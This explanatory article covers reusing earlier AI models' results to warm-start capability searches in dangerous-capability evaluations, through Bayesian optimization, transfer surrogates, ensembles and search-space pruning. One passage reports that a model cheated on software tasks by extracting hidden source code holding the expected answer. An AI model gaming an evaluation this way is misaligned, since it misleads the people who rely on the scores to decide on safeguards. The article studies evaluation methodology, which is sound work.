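# Starting a new AI model's capability search from earlier models' results

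## What is a capability search, and why start it from an earlier model's results?

A capability search is the process of trying many configurations of an AI model to find the highest performance it can reach on a set of tasks. AI developers and outside testers run these searches before a release to learn whether a model could, for instance, carry out a cyberattack or help a novice make a biological weapon. The score depends heavily on the configuration, and there are too many possible configurations to test them all, so testers usually start a new version's search with whatever worked on the previous one. Starting with information from earlier models is called a warm start, and starting without any is called a cold start.

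Most research on warm starts is about tuning ordinary machine-learning systems. Research on set-ups for language models mostly uses general benchmarks and has few results from tests of dangerous capabilities. Conclusions about dangerous-capability tests therefore rest partly on analogy.

### Configurations, scaffolds and elicitation

In a simple security exercise, a tester gives a language model access to a practice web server with a deliberate flaw and asks it to retrieve a text file hidden there. The model only produces text, so a program called a scaffold (many papers call it a harness) has to pass it the task, read the command it proposes, run that command on an isolated machine and return the output. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of tokens, the fragments of text in which it reads and writes. A scaffold may only run this loop, or it may also condense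 old output when the transcript grows too long, or start more copies of the model and give them parts of the job.

The tester also writes a prompt and chooses the model's tools, how much it reasons before acting, and its token budget. A configuration is one complete set of all these choices.

Elicitation is the wider work of getting a model to show its full ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Elicitation also includes further training of the model.

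METR (2024), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a typical case in its elicitation guidelines, in which an agent (a model acting through a scaffold) submits its answer unchecked although it has plenty of tokens left. Evaluators can fix this by having the scaffold show the agent how many tokens remain and remind it to check its work. METR calls such a failure "spurious" because the fix is easy and works on nearly any task, and it asks evaluators to fix every spurious failure they find. Faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept is a "real" failure, with no obvious fix. METR also describes "tradeoffs", where a fix that helps on one task can hurt on another. For example, an agent that carefully checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes. These categories were informed guesses that METR had not yet confirmed by experiment.

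Set-up can matter more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, reports that METR found in 2024 that elicitation made much more difference than model version on certain agent tasks. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. METR's result holds for the tasks it tried, and AISI's wide range suggests that the gain varies a good deal. Still, readers can learn little about a model from a score published without its configuration.

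### The search as an optimization problem

Let v stand for a version of a model, x for one configuration, and X for the set of all configurations the evaluators could try. Write f_v(x) for the average score that version v would reach in configuration x over endlessly many runs. The evaluators want

x_best = the configuration x in X that maximizes f_v(x).

They have no formula for f_v. They can only pick a configuration, run the model and observe a score

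y = f_v(x) + noise,

and they can afford only a limited number of runs. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization*, state the same problem for any function that is expensive to evaluate, whether it describes a new material or a sensor network.

Scores can be very noisy. In one METR example, an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 in six attempts at a task with a ten-point scale. METR treats such a spread as a warning that the instructions may be ambiguous, the scaffold may sometimes crash, or a lucky guess may earn a high score. The six scores average 3.3, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, so another configuration would have to score far higher before we could tell the two apart from six runs of each.

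The space also grows quickly. Four scaffolds, five prompts, three reasoning settings and three token budgets make 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 180 configurations. Running each one six times takes 1,080 runs on a single task and 21,600 on a set of twenty tasks. Adding a choice between two sets of tools would double these totals. Real spaces are larger because a prompt can be any text.

Evaluators could save effort by changing one component of a default configuration at a time, which takes only 12 configurations instead of 180, but this works badly when components interact. *Evolving Excellence* (2025), a study of automated tuning for agents, argues that prompts, tool descriptions, worked examples and retry rules affect one another, so tuning the prompt alone leads to lower performance. METR's tradeoff illustrates this kind of interaction, since an instruction to check every step may raise the score under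 a large token budget and lower it under a small one. The method in *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026) handles the large number of possible configurations by splitting the decision between two learned policies, one that picks the workflow, tools and budget and another that composes the prompt.

### How Bayesian optimization chooses the next test

Bayesian optimization is a search method for functions like f_v. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to choose the next configuration. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes it as suited to functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate; it tolerates noise and works best with fewer than 20 continuous dimensions.

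The search starts with a few tests. The optimizer then fits a surrogate model, most often a Gaussian process, to the scores. For each untried configuration, the surrogate predicts a score μ(x) with an uncertainty σ(x). A configuration that closely resembles a tested one gets a predicted score close to that one's and a small uncertainty, while one unlike anything tested gets a large uncertainty.

An acquisition function turns the two numbers into a decision. One common rule is the upper confidence bound,

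UCB(x) = μ(x) + β σ(x),

where β sets how strongly the search favours the unknown. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100, that the best configuration so far scored 52, and that two candidates remain:

| Candidate | μ | σ | UCB with β = 1 | UCB with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scaffold, double the token budget | 55 | 4 | 59 | 63 |
| A scaffold nobody has tried | 45 | 12 | 57 | 69 |

With β = 1 the optimizer tests the larger budget, and with β = 2 it tests the new scaffold, whose predicted score is lower but whose true score could be much higher. If the new scaffold scores 61, the optimizer adds that result to its data and refits the surrogate, which raises the predictions for other configurations with the same scaffold and makes them less uncertain. The optimizer repeats this cycle until no runs are left, then returns the configuration with the best observed score.

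Another widely used rule, expected improvement, scores a candidate by how much it would beat the best result so far on average, counting any shortfall as zero. Wang and colleagues point out that this rule tends to explore around the initial best point before it searches more widely. When there are few runs, the starting point can therefore determine where most of them go.

Before the first test, the surrogate has only its prior, the assumptions about configurations that the evaluators build in. In a cold start, the prior contains very little information. *Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier work usually set the prior prediction to zero or to a simple linear function. The paper attributes the slowness of cold starts to this early stage, because a few observations cannot produce an accurate surrogate, and an inaccurate surrogate guides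 the search poorly.

The method is an imperfect fit for capability searches because scaffolds are categories and prompts are text, while Frazier's guidance concerns continuous settings. Some surrogates can handle categories. Random forests, for example, average many decision trees and use the disagreement among them as the uncertainty. Bai and colleagues describe applications such as database settings, chip design and the training settings of machine-learning models. Success in those areas is a reason to try the method on language-model agents, but it does not show how much the method would help.

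### Formal and informal reuse

Reuse is formal when an optimizer receives a list of the configurations tried on the earlier model and their scores. Bai and colleagues explain why this can help. Engineers must optimize many systems again whenever the model or the code changes, and the best configuration may change each time. But the regions of good and bad configurations may still resemble the old ones, and an optimizer can use that resemblance in its starting points, search space, surrogate model or acquisition function.

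People can reuse earlier results informally, without an optimizer, by keeping the scaffold and prompts that worked last time, adjusting them a little and running the tests. METR's guidelines are compatible with this. They tell evaluators to use the highest-performing version of the scaffold, but allow them to test only some versions if they can justify the selection, for example with results on a relevant benchmark. The search that follows is also manual, with evaluators reading failed runs, fixing the most important causes of failure and repeating the process.

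The two kinds of reuse can go wrong in different ways. An optimizer with a surrogate uses old results as uncertain predictions, which new results can overrule. In the example above, a team that keeps one scaffold and one prompt cuts the space from 180 configurations to 9. If the new model would do best in one of the other 171, testing those nine can't reveal it. Some formal methods also shrink the space, but their rule for doing so is at least written down. AISI calls current elicitation methods "poorly transferable across models and tasks", which is a reason to take the risk of missing the best configuration seriously.

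### Why the search starts again with every release

A new version of a model has its own function f_v, so an earlier version's score cannot be used as its score. Developers' safety rules reflect this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its procedure for handling severe risks, covers every frontier model it plans to deploy externally. The framework also covers major changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as opening it to fine-tuning. Agents used only inside the company are covered if they substantially advance the frontier. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

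New model versions arrive quickly, so one capability search soon gives way to the next. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 investigating AI development at Anthropic and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, learned that the company had completed training runs for three unreleased models, in July, August–September and September–October. METR also estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can check only part of the case for METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

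The time before a decision can be just a few days. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported that internal evaluations "over the past few days", together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release. On LessWrong, annawang (2026) proposes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* a minimum period of safety testing before any other internal use of a new model, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, since some problems of more capable models are hard to find quickly.

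Ten days would not be enough for an exhaustive search of even the small example. Evaluators would have to complete 90 runs an hour, day and night, to finish all 21,600, and if each run took two hours, they would need 180 running at once. Evaluators' time is also a constraint, because METR asks them to read every final test run in which the agent fell short of the best score and write down why it failed.

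### Why a measured capability is a lower bound

Call the configuration that the search ends with x_found. Whatever it is,

f_v(x_found) ≤ f_v(x_best),

so a search that misses the best configuration reports a capability lower than the real one. The set X also keeps growing after the test, as users invent scaffolds that did not exist when the evaluators did their work. OpenAI's framework accordingly treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", even though its tests use the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses.

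The error matters because safety decisions rest on the number. Suppose a developer sets a warning threshold at 50 and the model could reach 62, but the search stops at 44. Under OpenAI's framework, when automated tests stay below their thresholds, the internal committee that reviews them may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. An underestimate can therefore end the inquiry, whereas an overestimate would more likely lead to extra safeguards or to a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts, which might expose the mistake. The capability level assigned to a model also affects its safeguards. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated its three new models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk and fitted safeguards to match, but judged that none reached that level in AI self-improvement.

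AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects to settling for a lower bound on capabilities when the whole purpose of testing is to set an upper bound. The objection is logically sound, and METR's guidelines only partly answer it. They ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the result. This process gives a judgement about how far additional effort would raise the score, which is weaker than a proof but much more informative than the raw score.

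The inequality applies to true averages, but a reported score can still be too high, for example because the model cheated. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship, on a set of software tasks, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR counted runs with cheating. METR also believes that a scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so a search that only maximizes the score might end up favoring configurations that encourage cheating.

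Luck is another cause. If all 180 configurations in the example were equally good and each average had a standard error of 1.7 points, the highest average would be expected to exceed the true value by about 4.5 points, assuming normally distributed errors. Measuring again guards against this. In the procedure that METR (2024) published alongside its guidelines, evaluators elicit the model's capabilities on one set of tasks, then run it repeatedly on a separate test set. This takes runs that they could have used for searching.

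## How can an optimizer learn from an earlier model's results?

The surrogate model is the most studied of the four parts of an optimizer that can use old results, according to a survey by Bai and colleagues. Each old result consists of a model version, a configuration, an average score and an estimate of the noise in that average.

Researchers have tested the methods on artificial functions and machine-learning systems. They call each earlier problem a task, such as a dataset on which someone has already tuned a classifier. In a capability search, each earlier model version counts as an earlier task.

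### Testing the old best configurations first

The simplest method changes only how the search begins. The optimizer first tests the new model with the configurations that scored best on earlier versions, adds the scores to its data, and then continues as it would without earlier results.

With many old searches on file, the optimizer also has to pick whose winners to try. Bai and colleagues describe a rule that Feurer, Springenberg and Hutter developed for tuning classifiers. It characterizes each dataset by a list m of 46 measured features, computes the distance

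d(new, old) = ‖m_new − m_old‖

and takes the best configuration from each of the nearest datasets. An alternative distance is one minus the correlation between the scores that the same configurations reached on both datasets. It is less obvious what to measure about a language model. Evaluators could use release order or general benchmark scores, but neither necessarily predicts which scaffold suits a model.

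If the old and new models do best with different configurations, the damage is limited, because every score in the optimizer's data comes from the new model. In the earlier example with twenty tasks, testing three old winners six times each takes 360 runs. If all three do badly, the search loses little beyond those runs. However, expected improvement tends to stay near the best early result, so starting points that share one scaffold may keep the search on that scaffold for a while. Bai and colleagues also cover a method by Wei and colleagues that reduces this risk. It adjusts a random set of starting points on the old tasks until the set includes both a configuration with a high predicted score and one with high uncertainty.

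Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2016), in *Warm Starting Bayesian Optimization*, object that this approach uses only a fraction of the old data. An earlier search also tested many configurations that were not the best, and their scores contain information about where the good regions end.

### A joint model of old and new versions

A surrogate can use every old result if it covers all versions at once. A Gaussian process makes its predictions with a kernel, a function that gives the covariance between any two scores. Swersky, Snoek and Adams (2013), in *Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, make the version part of the input and multiply two kernels:

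K((x, v), (x′, v′)) = K_version(v, v′) × K_config(x, x′).

Suppose that the scores of two versions have a correlation of 0.8, and that two similar prompts have a correlation of 0.5 on any one version. The first prompt's score on the old version then has a correlation of 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5) with the second prompt's score on the new version. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (2020) describes an optimizer that estimates how strongly the tasks correlate while testing only the task of interest. Once it has enough results to estimate this, the old results serve as additional observations without further testing.

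This kernel uses one correlation for the whole space. A new model might rank token budgets just as its predecessor did and rank scaffolds quite differently, and a single number cannot express that. Poloczek and colleagues therefore model the difference between versions as a function of the configuration:

f_old(x) = f_new(x) + d_old(x).

Both f_new and d_old are unknown, and each gets its own Gaussian process. If the differences of separate old versions are independent, the covariance between two scores is

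Cov(f_i(x), f_j(x′)) = K_new(x, x′) + [K_i(x, x′) if i and j are the same old version].

Scores from two different versions have only K_new in common. Two scores from the same old version also share that version's peculiarities, which K_i represents. The surrogate then predicts the new model's score in any configuration with the usual formulas for a Gaussian process:

μ(x) = μ_0(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + D)⁻¹ (y − μ_0)

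σ²(x) = K_new(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + D)⁻¹ k(x).

Here y lists all old and new scores, and μ_0 gives the predictions before any data. D contains the noise variances, K contains the covariances among all the tested pairs of version and configuration, and k(x) contains the covariances between those pairs and the new model's score at x. The prediction starts from the prior and changes according to y − μ_0, the differences between the observed scores and the prior predictions. A difference has more influence if the kernel strongly correlates that result with the new model's score at x, and less if the result is noisy or repeats what other results already show.

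With the kernels Poloczek and colleagues use, any two versions are positively correlated before data arrive, because both contain K_new, even though the paper lists not requiring positive correlation between tasks as an advantage. The actual advantage is that results can shift d_old enough to reverse the order of configurations in one region without changing it elsewhere.

Where the versions disagree, the surrogate has to learn d_old from new tests, and its starting assumptions affect how quickly it does so. In the experiments, the average difference starts at zero, which is a poor fit if a new release scores higher almost everywhere. Suppose the release scores 15 points higher in every configuration. Each test then comes out 15 points above its prediction, but if the surrogate assumes that d_old changes quickly across the space, it raises its predictions only near the tested points, and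 the search stays close to whatever it tried first. Poloczek and colleagues mention that a constant could replace the zero, which would let the surrogate apply the improvement everywhere.

Assuming that the differences between the new model and each earlier one are independent can also mislead the optimizer. Two earlier versions may fall short of the new one in the same way, perhaps because neither could use a scaffold with many sub-agents. The surrogate then treats their low scores with that scaffold as two separate pieces of evidence, although they have a common cause. Poloczek and colleagues sketch an extension that models correlations among the old tasks.

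Bai and colleagues describe a related method, by Golovin and colleagues, that uses the order of releases. The optimizer fits a Gaussian process to the first version's results, another to the differences between the second version's results and that prediction, and so on. The mean prediction for the new model is the sum of these layers' means. Its uncertainty is a weighted geometric average of the newest layer's uncertainty and that of the layers below, σ = σ_top^β × σ_below^(1−β), in which β grows with the newest version's share of the results. With 50 old results, 5 new ones and equal weight for each result, β is 1/11. If the old layers give a configuration an uncertainty of 2 points and the new layer gives it 10, the combined value is 2.3 points, even though nobody has tried it on the new model. An upper-confidence-bound rule would then be unlikely to choose that configuration unless its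 predicted score was high.

Joy and colleagues treat each old score as a noisier measurement of the new model. When new scores differ from the old surrogate's predictions, the optimizer raises the assumed noise level, which gives the old results less influence.

The evidence for these methods is strongest when tasks differ only slightly. In one of their two test suites, Poloczek and colleagues simulate an inventory system whose demand, delivery times and costs shift by a few percent from one problem to the next, and their method beat cold starts there. They assume that scores change continuously with the settings, and their experiments use at most eight settings. Changes between model releases can be larger, and scaffolds do not lie on a continuous scale.

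### What one old score is worth

The value of an old result depends mostly on how strongly the earlier model's scores correlate with the new model's. Suppose evaluators know exactly what the earlier model scored in one configuration. Let s² be the prior variance of the new model's score in that configuration, n² the noise variance of one run on the new model, and r the correlation between the old and new scores.

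Knowing the old score reduces the variance of the new one from s² to s²(1 − r²). Precision, which is one divided by the variance, rises from 1/s² to 1/(s²(1 − r²)), a gain of

r² / ((1 − r²) s²).

Each run on the new model adds precision of 1/n². Dividing the gain by this amount gives the number of direct runs that the old score replaces:

worth = r²/(1 − r²) × n²/s².

With equal variances, the last factor is 1. In practice, evaluators estimate the old score from a limited number of runs. If they average N runs with the same noise, r² in the formula becomes r² × s²/(s² + n²/N). The table shows how many direct runs on the new model one old score is worth when n² and s² are equal.

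| Correlation r | Old score known exactly | Old score from 6 runs | Old score from 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Measuring the earlier model more carefully adds almost nothing if the two versions are only weakly related, because the weak relationship limits how much an optimizer can learn from the old results. The quality of the old measurement becomes the limit when the versions are closely related, and even at a correlation of 1, an old score from six runs could replace only six runs of the new model.

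Equal variances are plausible if a run is one pass through all twenty tasks. METR's six attempts at a ten-point task had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. If all twenty tasks were that noisy and independent, the average for one pass would have a standard deviation of about 9 points on a scale of 100, close to the assumed prior standard deviation of 10 points. If a run were instead a single attempt at one noisy task, n² would be much larger than s², and one old average could replace dozens of attempts.

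The formula is simpler in the model of Poloczek and colleagues, where r² equals the variance of f_new divided by the sum of the variances of f_new and d_old. An exactly known old score is then worth n² divided by the variance of d_old. If the versions typically differ by 5 points in a given configuration and one pass has noise of 10 points, the old score is worth four passes. If they typically differ by 20 points, it is worth a quarter of a pass.

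The formula assumes that the optimizer uses the right correlation. Suppose both versions have a prior mean of 40 and a prior standard deviation of 10, and a configuration scored 60 on the old model. If the optimizer assumes r = 0.8, it predicts a new score of 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 56, with an uncertainty of 6. If the versions are unrelated and the true score is 40, three passes through the tasks bring the estimate down to about 48 on average, and further tests move it closer to 40.

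The opposite error, where a configuration scored poorly on the old model but would score well on the new one, is harder to correct. A configuration that scored 20 on the old model gets a prediction of 24 with the same uncertainty of 6. Under the upper confidence bound with β = 2, its value is 24 + 2 × 6 = 36, while a configuration with no old result gets 40 + 2 × 10 = 60. The optimizer may never test the first one. A search therefore tends to correct predictions that are too high but keep those that are too low, which leads to underestimates in a capability evaluation.

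### Estimating the correlation from a few results

Optimizers usually have to estimate r from the same few results they want to use. Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, show that these estimates can be far off. In one experiment, they built artificial old and new tasks with a true correlation of 0.80 and gave the joint model eight results from the new task and eight from each old one. The average estimate was 0.11 on one test function and 0.15 on another. In seven of ten repetitions on each function, the estimated correlation had the wrong sign for at least one old task.

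An estimate near zero makes the optimizer ignore useful results, so the search is roughly a cold start. An estimate with the wrong sign is worse, because the search would avoid the old model's best configurations. With r = −0.8, the configuration that scored 60 in the example above would get a prediction of 24.

Hvarfner and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. One is the way optimizers put versions on a common scale. Optimizers commonly subtract each task's average score and divide by its standard deviation, and both numbers are uncertain when they come from few results. For perfectly related tasks with N old results, the resulting relative error in the estimated correlation has a standard deviation of about √(1/(2N)), which is 20% for twelve results.

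The other cause remains even when the scales match perfectly. If N configurations have scores on both versions, the variance of the estimated correlation cannot fall below

(1 − r²)² / (N (1 + r²)).

For r = 0.8 and N = 8, the standard error is therefore at least 0.10. Estimates of 0.7 and 0.9 would both be unsurprising, yet an exactly known old score is worth 1.0 run if r = 0.7 and 4.3 runs if r = 0.9. The true uncertainty is greater when the old and new searches tested different configurations, because the surrogate must then compare scores it has partly interpolated.

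These errors caused negative transfer even in an unusually easy setting. Hvarfner and colleagues built the old tasks as exact linear copies of the new one, apart from noise, so every old result should have helped. The standard joint model still did worse than a cold start on most of the test functions.

They recommend that the optimizer estimate each task's average and scale as part of the surrogate, rule out negative correlations, and retest some of the old configurations on the new task. When all eight tests on the new task repeated old configurations, the average estimated correlation rose to 0.62 on one function and 0.49 on the other, and the number of repetitions with the wrong sign fell to one in ten and three in ten, respectively. But retesting did not consistently find better configurations, because it does not explore new ones. With the other two remedies, the joint model performed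 as well as a cold start on the simpler functions but still did worse on the harder ones.

Retesting old configurations adds little work, since many evaluators would do so anyway to compare releases. Ruling out negative correlations also seems reasonable for successive versions of one model over the whole space, although it does not suit a prompt instruction that helped the old model but hurts the new one.

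### Weighting separate models by how well they rank

An optimizer can avoid a joint model altogether by keeping a separate surrogate for each old search and averaging their predictions with those of a surrogate fitted to the new model. Feurer, Letham and Bakshy (2018), in *Scalable Meta-Learning for Bayesian Optimization*, call their version the ranking-weighted Gaussian process ensemble. Its predictions are

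μ(x) = Σ w_i μ_i(x) and σ²(x) = Σ w_i² σ_i²(x),

where i runs over the old surrogates and the new one.

The weights depend on how well each surrogate ranks the configurations that the optimizer has already tested on the new model. Suppose configurations A, B, C and D scored 44, 52, 38 and 47, so the correct order is B, D, A, C. The surrogate of an earlier version from March predicted 40, 45, 35 and 41. These predictions are all too low, but their order is correct, so the surrogate misranks none of the six pairs. The surrogate of a January version predicted 50, 42, 30 and 45, which gives the order A, D, B, C and misranks three of the six pairs.

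Counting misranked pairs works well for new releases. If a release improves every score by a similar amount, the old surrogate still identifies the right configurations and keeps its weight. Bai and colleagues describe a selection rule by Ramachandran and colleagues that instead scores an old task by its squared prediction error. That rule would penalize the March surrogate for predicting scores that are too low, even though it correctly identifies where to search.

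Since a surrogate's predictions are uncertain, Feurer and colleagues draw many random samples from them and count the misranked pairs in each. A surrogate's weight is the share of samples in which it has the fewest misranked pairs. If the new model's surrogate ties for the fewest, the sample counts only toward its weight. That surrogate would look too accurate on the points it was fitted to, so the method predicts each of those points from the others.

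When there are many poor surrogates, some can still receive weight by luck. With five new results, a surrogate that ranks at random gets the order right on average once in 120 samples. Among 200 such surrogates, the chance that at least one gets it right in a given sample is above 80%. Feurer and colleagues therefore drop an old surrogate if its median number of errors exceeds the 95th percentile of the errors of the new model's own surrogate. When they tuned a classifier with 49 old searches available, more than half of the old surrogates had zero weight from the start, and only about ten surrogates were still in use at the end. Cutoffs at the 80th and 99th percentiles gave similar results.

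When configurations rank differently on the old and new versions, an old surrogate makes more ranking errors as new tests accumulate, while the new surrogate improves. The weight therefore shifts to the new surrogate, and the search gradually becomes an ordinary one. In tests on an image-classification platform at Facebook, the new surrogate had half of the weight after 20 evaluations. The method does not require estimating a correlation, and a surrogate that ranks configurations backwards loses its weight.

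The check only covers configurations that the optimizer has tested on the new model. If they all use the old scaffold, an earlier version's surrogate may rank them perfectly but be wrong about every other scaffold. The variance formula also ignores disagreement between surrogates. If two surrogates with equal weights predict 30 and 70 for a configuration, each with an uncertainty of 10, the ensemble predicts 50 with an uncertainty of 7.1, which is lower than that of either surrogate. An acquisition function that favors uncertain configurations would not account for the disagreement. An older ensemble by Wistuba and colleagues avoids part of this problem by using only the new surrogate's variance, but its users must choose a threshold for how similar an old task has to be.

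Differences in scale also remain a problem because the averaged predictions depend on the level of the scores, although the ranking errors do not. Feurer and colleagues therefore standardize the scores of each search first. Hvarfner and colleagues found that the ensemble, like the joint model, is sensitive to errors in that step. Bai and colleagues describe an alternative by Salinas and colleagues that replaces each score with its rank within its task and maps the ranks onto a normal distribution.

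### Learning the prior or the search rule from many earlier searches

The methods so far use the individual results of old searches. An optimizer can also learn general patterns from them, such as which configurations tend to do well on any version and which ones vary the most. If M earlier versions have scores y_1(x) to y_M(x) in the same configurations, the simplest learned prior is their average and covariance:

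m(x) = (1/M) Σ y_i(x)

k(x, x′) = (1/(M − 1)) Σ (y_i(x) − m(x)) (y_i(x′) − m(x′)).

Bai and colleagues call a method of this kind MetaBO, a name that other researchers use for a learned acquisition function. The method replaces the vague prior of a cold start with one based on earlier models' results. Suppose three earlier versions scored 40, 46 and 52 in one configuration. The new model's prior for that configuration has a mean of 46 and a standard deviation of 6. The optimizer then updates this prior with new results as usual.

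The method assumes that the score functions of all versions are independent draws from one distribution, which is doubtful because successive releases usually improve. If the three scores were in release order, the next one would probably be closer to 58 than to 46. A configuration that only became useful with the newest release would look consistently bad, with a small standard deviation, so the search would be unlikely to try it.

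Having few old searches is another obstacle. After t tests on the new model, MetaBO multiplies its estimated variance by (M − 1)/(M − t − 1), where M is the number of old searches, to correct for M being small. With searches from four earlier versions, the factor is 1.5 after one test and 3 after two, and after three tests the formula divides by zero. HyperBO, its successor, no longer requires the same configurations in every old search, but Hvarfner and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it is designed for around 24 old searches with hundreds of evaluations each. A developer with a handful of earlier releases could reach that many only by treating each combination of version and task set as a separate search, and those searches would not be independent.

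Neural networks can learn the common pattern as well. Perrone, Jenatton and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Adaptive Bayesian Linear Regression for Scalable Bayesian Optimization with Warm Start*, train one network that turns a configuration x into a list of features φ(x). Each version then has its own linear model on top:

score_v(x) = φ(x) · w_v + noise.

The optimizer can fit the weights w_v of a new version with few results, because the network has already learned which features are useful. It also avoids the cubic growth in computing time that limits Gaussian processes. If the features merely differ in importance for the new version, adjusting w_v can account for the change. But if a high reasoning setting, for example, made no difference to any older model, the network may barely represent it, and no choice of w_v can then give it a large effect. Perrone and colleagues train the network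 and the linear models together, so new results can in principle revise the features, but a few results from one version have little influence when the archive is large.

Other researchers transfer the search rule. Bai and colleagues report that Volpp and colleagues replace the acquisition function with a neural network and train it by reinforcement learning on old tasks that take fewer resources to evaluate. This method relies on the new task having a similar structure. If it does not, the learned rule may keep avoiding regions that were never worth testing on the old tasks, even if they are worth testing now.

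Swersky and colleagues built a rule for deciding where a run is most informative, including which version to run. It chooses the pair (x, v) with the largest value of

(H_now − H_after(x, v)) / cost(x, v),

where H is the entropy of the optimizer's belief about which configuration is best for the new model, a measure of its uncertainty. Old versions are often cheaper to run, so the rule might spend several runs on an earlier model in place of one on the new model. This only pays if the estimated correlation between the versions is right, and the results of Hvarfner and colleagues give reason for caution when there are few data.

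### Searching only where earlier models did well

An optimizer can also use old results to remove configurations from the search space before it starts. In its simplest form, it keeps

X_small = the configurations x in X with μ_old(x) ≥ c,

where μ_old is the surrogate of the earlier search and c is a threshold, for example one that keeps the best 20%. In the running example this leaves 36 of 180 configurations. Each run then covers a larger share of the space, and the surrogate has fewer possibilities to tell apart.

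The risk that the new model's best configuration falls outside the old top 20% depends on how strongly old and new scores correlate. If scores are normally distributed across the 180 configurations and the old scores are exact, the risk is about 3% at a correlation of 0.8, about 28% at 0.5, and 80% if the versions are unrelated.

Disagreement between versions does more lasting damage here than in the other methods, because new results cannot restore a configuration that the threshold has removed. Bai and colleagues mention methods that start with a small space and expand it step by step, which would let the search reach configurations that were excluded at first.

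### Prompts and agent configurations

All of these methods need a way to compare configurations, which is straightforward for learning rates but much harder for prompts. *Embedding by Elicitation* (2026) applies Bayesian optimization to system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request, and changes how the prompts are represented during the search. This makes old results harder to reuse, because the optimizer would have to convert each old prompt to the new representation before comparing it with a new one.

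Language models can also do part of the optimizer's work. *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025) examines LLAMBO, in which a language model proposes configurations and estimates their scores. LLAMBO gives the model a prompt describing the problem and the possible settings, then adds each new result to the prompt. The model bases its first proposals on general knowledge, before it has seen any results, so this warm start needs no archive of old searches. Evaluators could add an earlier version's results to the prompt. The study is about tuning machine-learning models, so it gives no evidence on whether this would help a capability search.

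A language model's general knowledge can also narrow a search. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) describes a language model agent that proposes a change, runs the evaluation, reads the error logs and keeps the change if the score improves. On one task, tuning the XGBoost prediction method, an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES did slightly better on average because it found unconventional settings that the language model's prior did not cover. A language model that knows the usual scaffolds might similarly overlook an unusual one that suits a newly released model.

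The closest case to transfer between language models comes from Hvarfner and colleagues, who optimized the mixture of 19 training data sources used to fine-tune Qwen2.5, an open model family, to follow instructions. They used results from the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters to help tune the version with 7 billion. The estimated correlation with the largest version was 0.48 for the smallest and 0.94 for the middle one. By the formula above with equal variances, an exactly known score would be worth 0.3 runs if it came from the smallest version and 7.6 runs if it came from the middle one. The corrected joint models were among the stronger methods across this and two other tuning problems, though no method was consistently the best.

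The Qwen result is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. The 0.48 and 0.94 come from a joint Gaussian process fitted to the data, and the search ran on a simulated score function drawn from that same process, because direct evaluation at every step would have taken too many resources. The Qwen versions also differ in size within one generation, while a capability search has to cope with changes in training between releases. None of the experiments on LLAMBO, XGBoost or Qwen transferred a search over prompts or scaffolds from one language model release to the next.

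## How much evaluation effort does a warm start save?

Researchers usually report the saving as a speedup, which is the number of configurations a cold start tests to reach a given score, divided by the number a warm start tests to reach the same score. A speedup of 2 means the warm start tests half as many configurations. Measured speedups range from 1.0 (no saving) to roughly 5, and the highest come from problems that hardly changed between searches.

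Most experiments on warm starts change the dataset but keep the same list of settings. A new model release can also change the list, for example by adding a reasoning level. Stoll, Franke and colleagues (2020) studied this harder case in *Hyperparameter Transfer Across Developer Adjustments*. When developers tune a learning algorithm and then change its code, the best settings or the available settings may change. Stoll and colleagues tuned neural networks and classifiers to measure how much a new search gains from the results of the old one.

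### Splitting the search space

Suppose evaluators searched over scaffolds, prompts, token budgets and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The new model has no temperature setting but lets users choose a reasoning level. The old and new search spaces then share a part:

X_old = X_both × X_only-old

X_new = X_both × X_only-new

X_both contains the scaffold, prompt and token budget, X_only-old contains the temperature, and X_only-new contains the reasoning level. To reuse the old results, an optimizer deletes the temperature from each one. Two old tests that differed only in temperature become two scores for the same partial configuration, so the optimizer no longer has the information to explain why the scores differ.

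Both models can also have the same setting but allow different values for it, as when the new model accepts larger token budgets. Stoll and colleagues handle added and removed values separately from added and removed settings.

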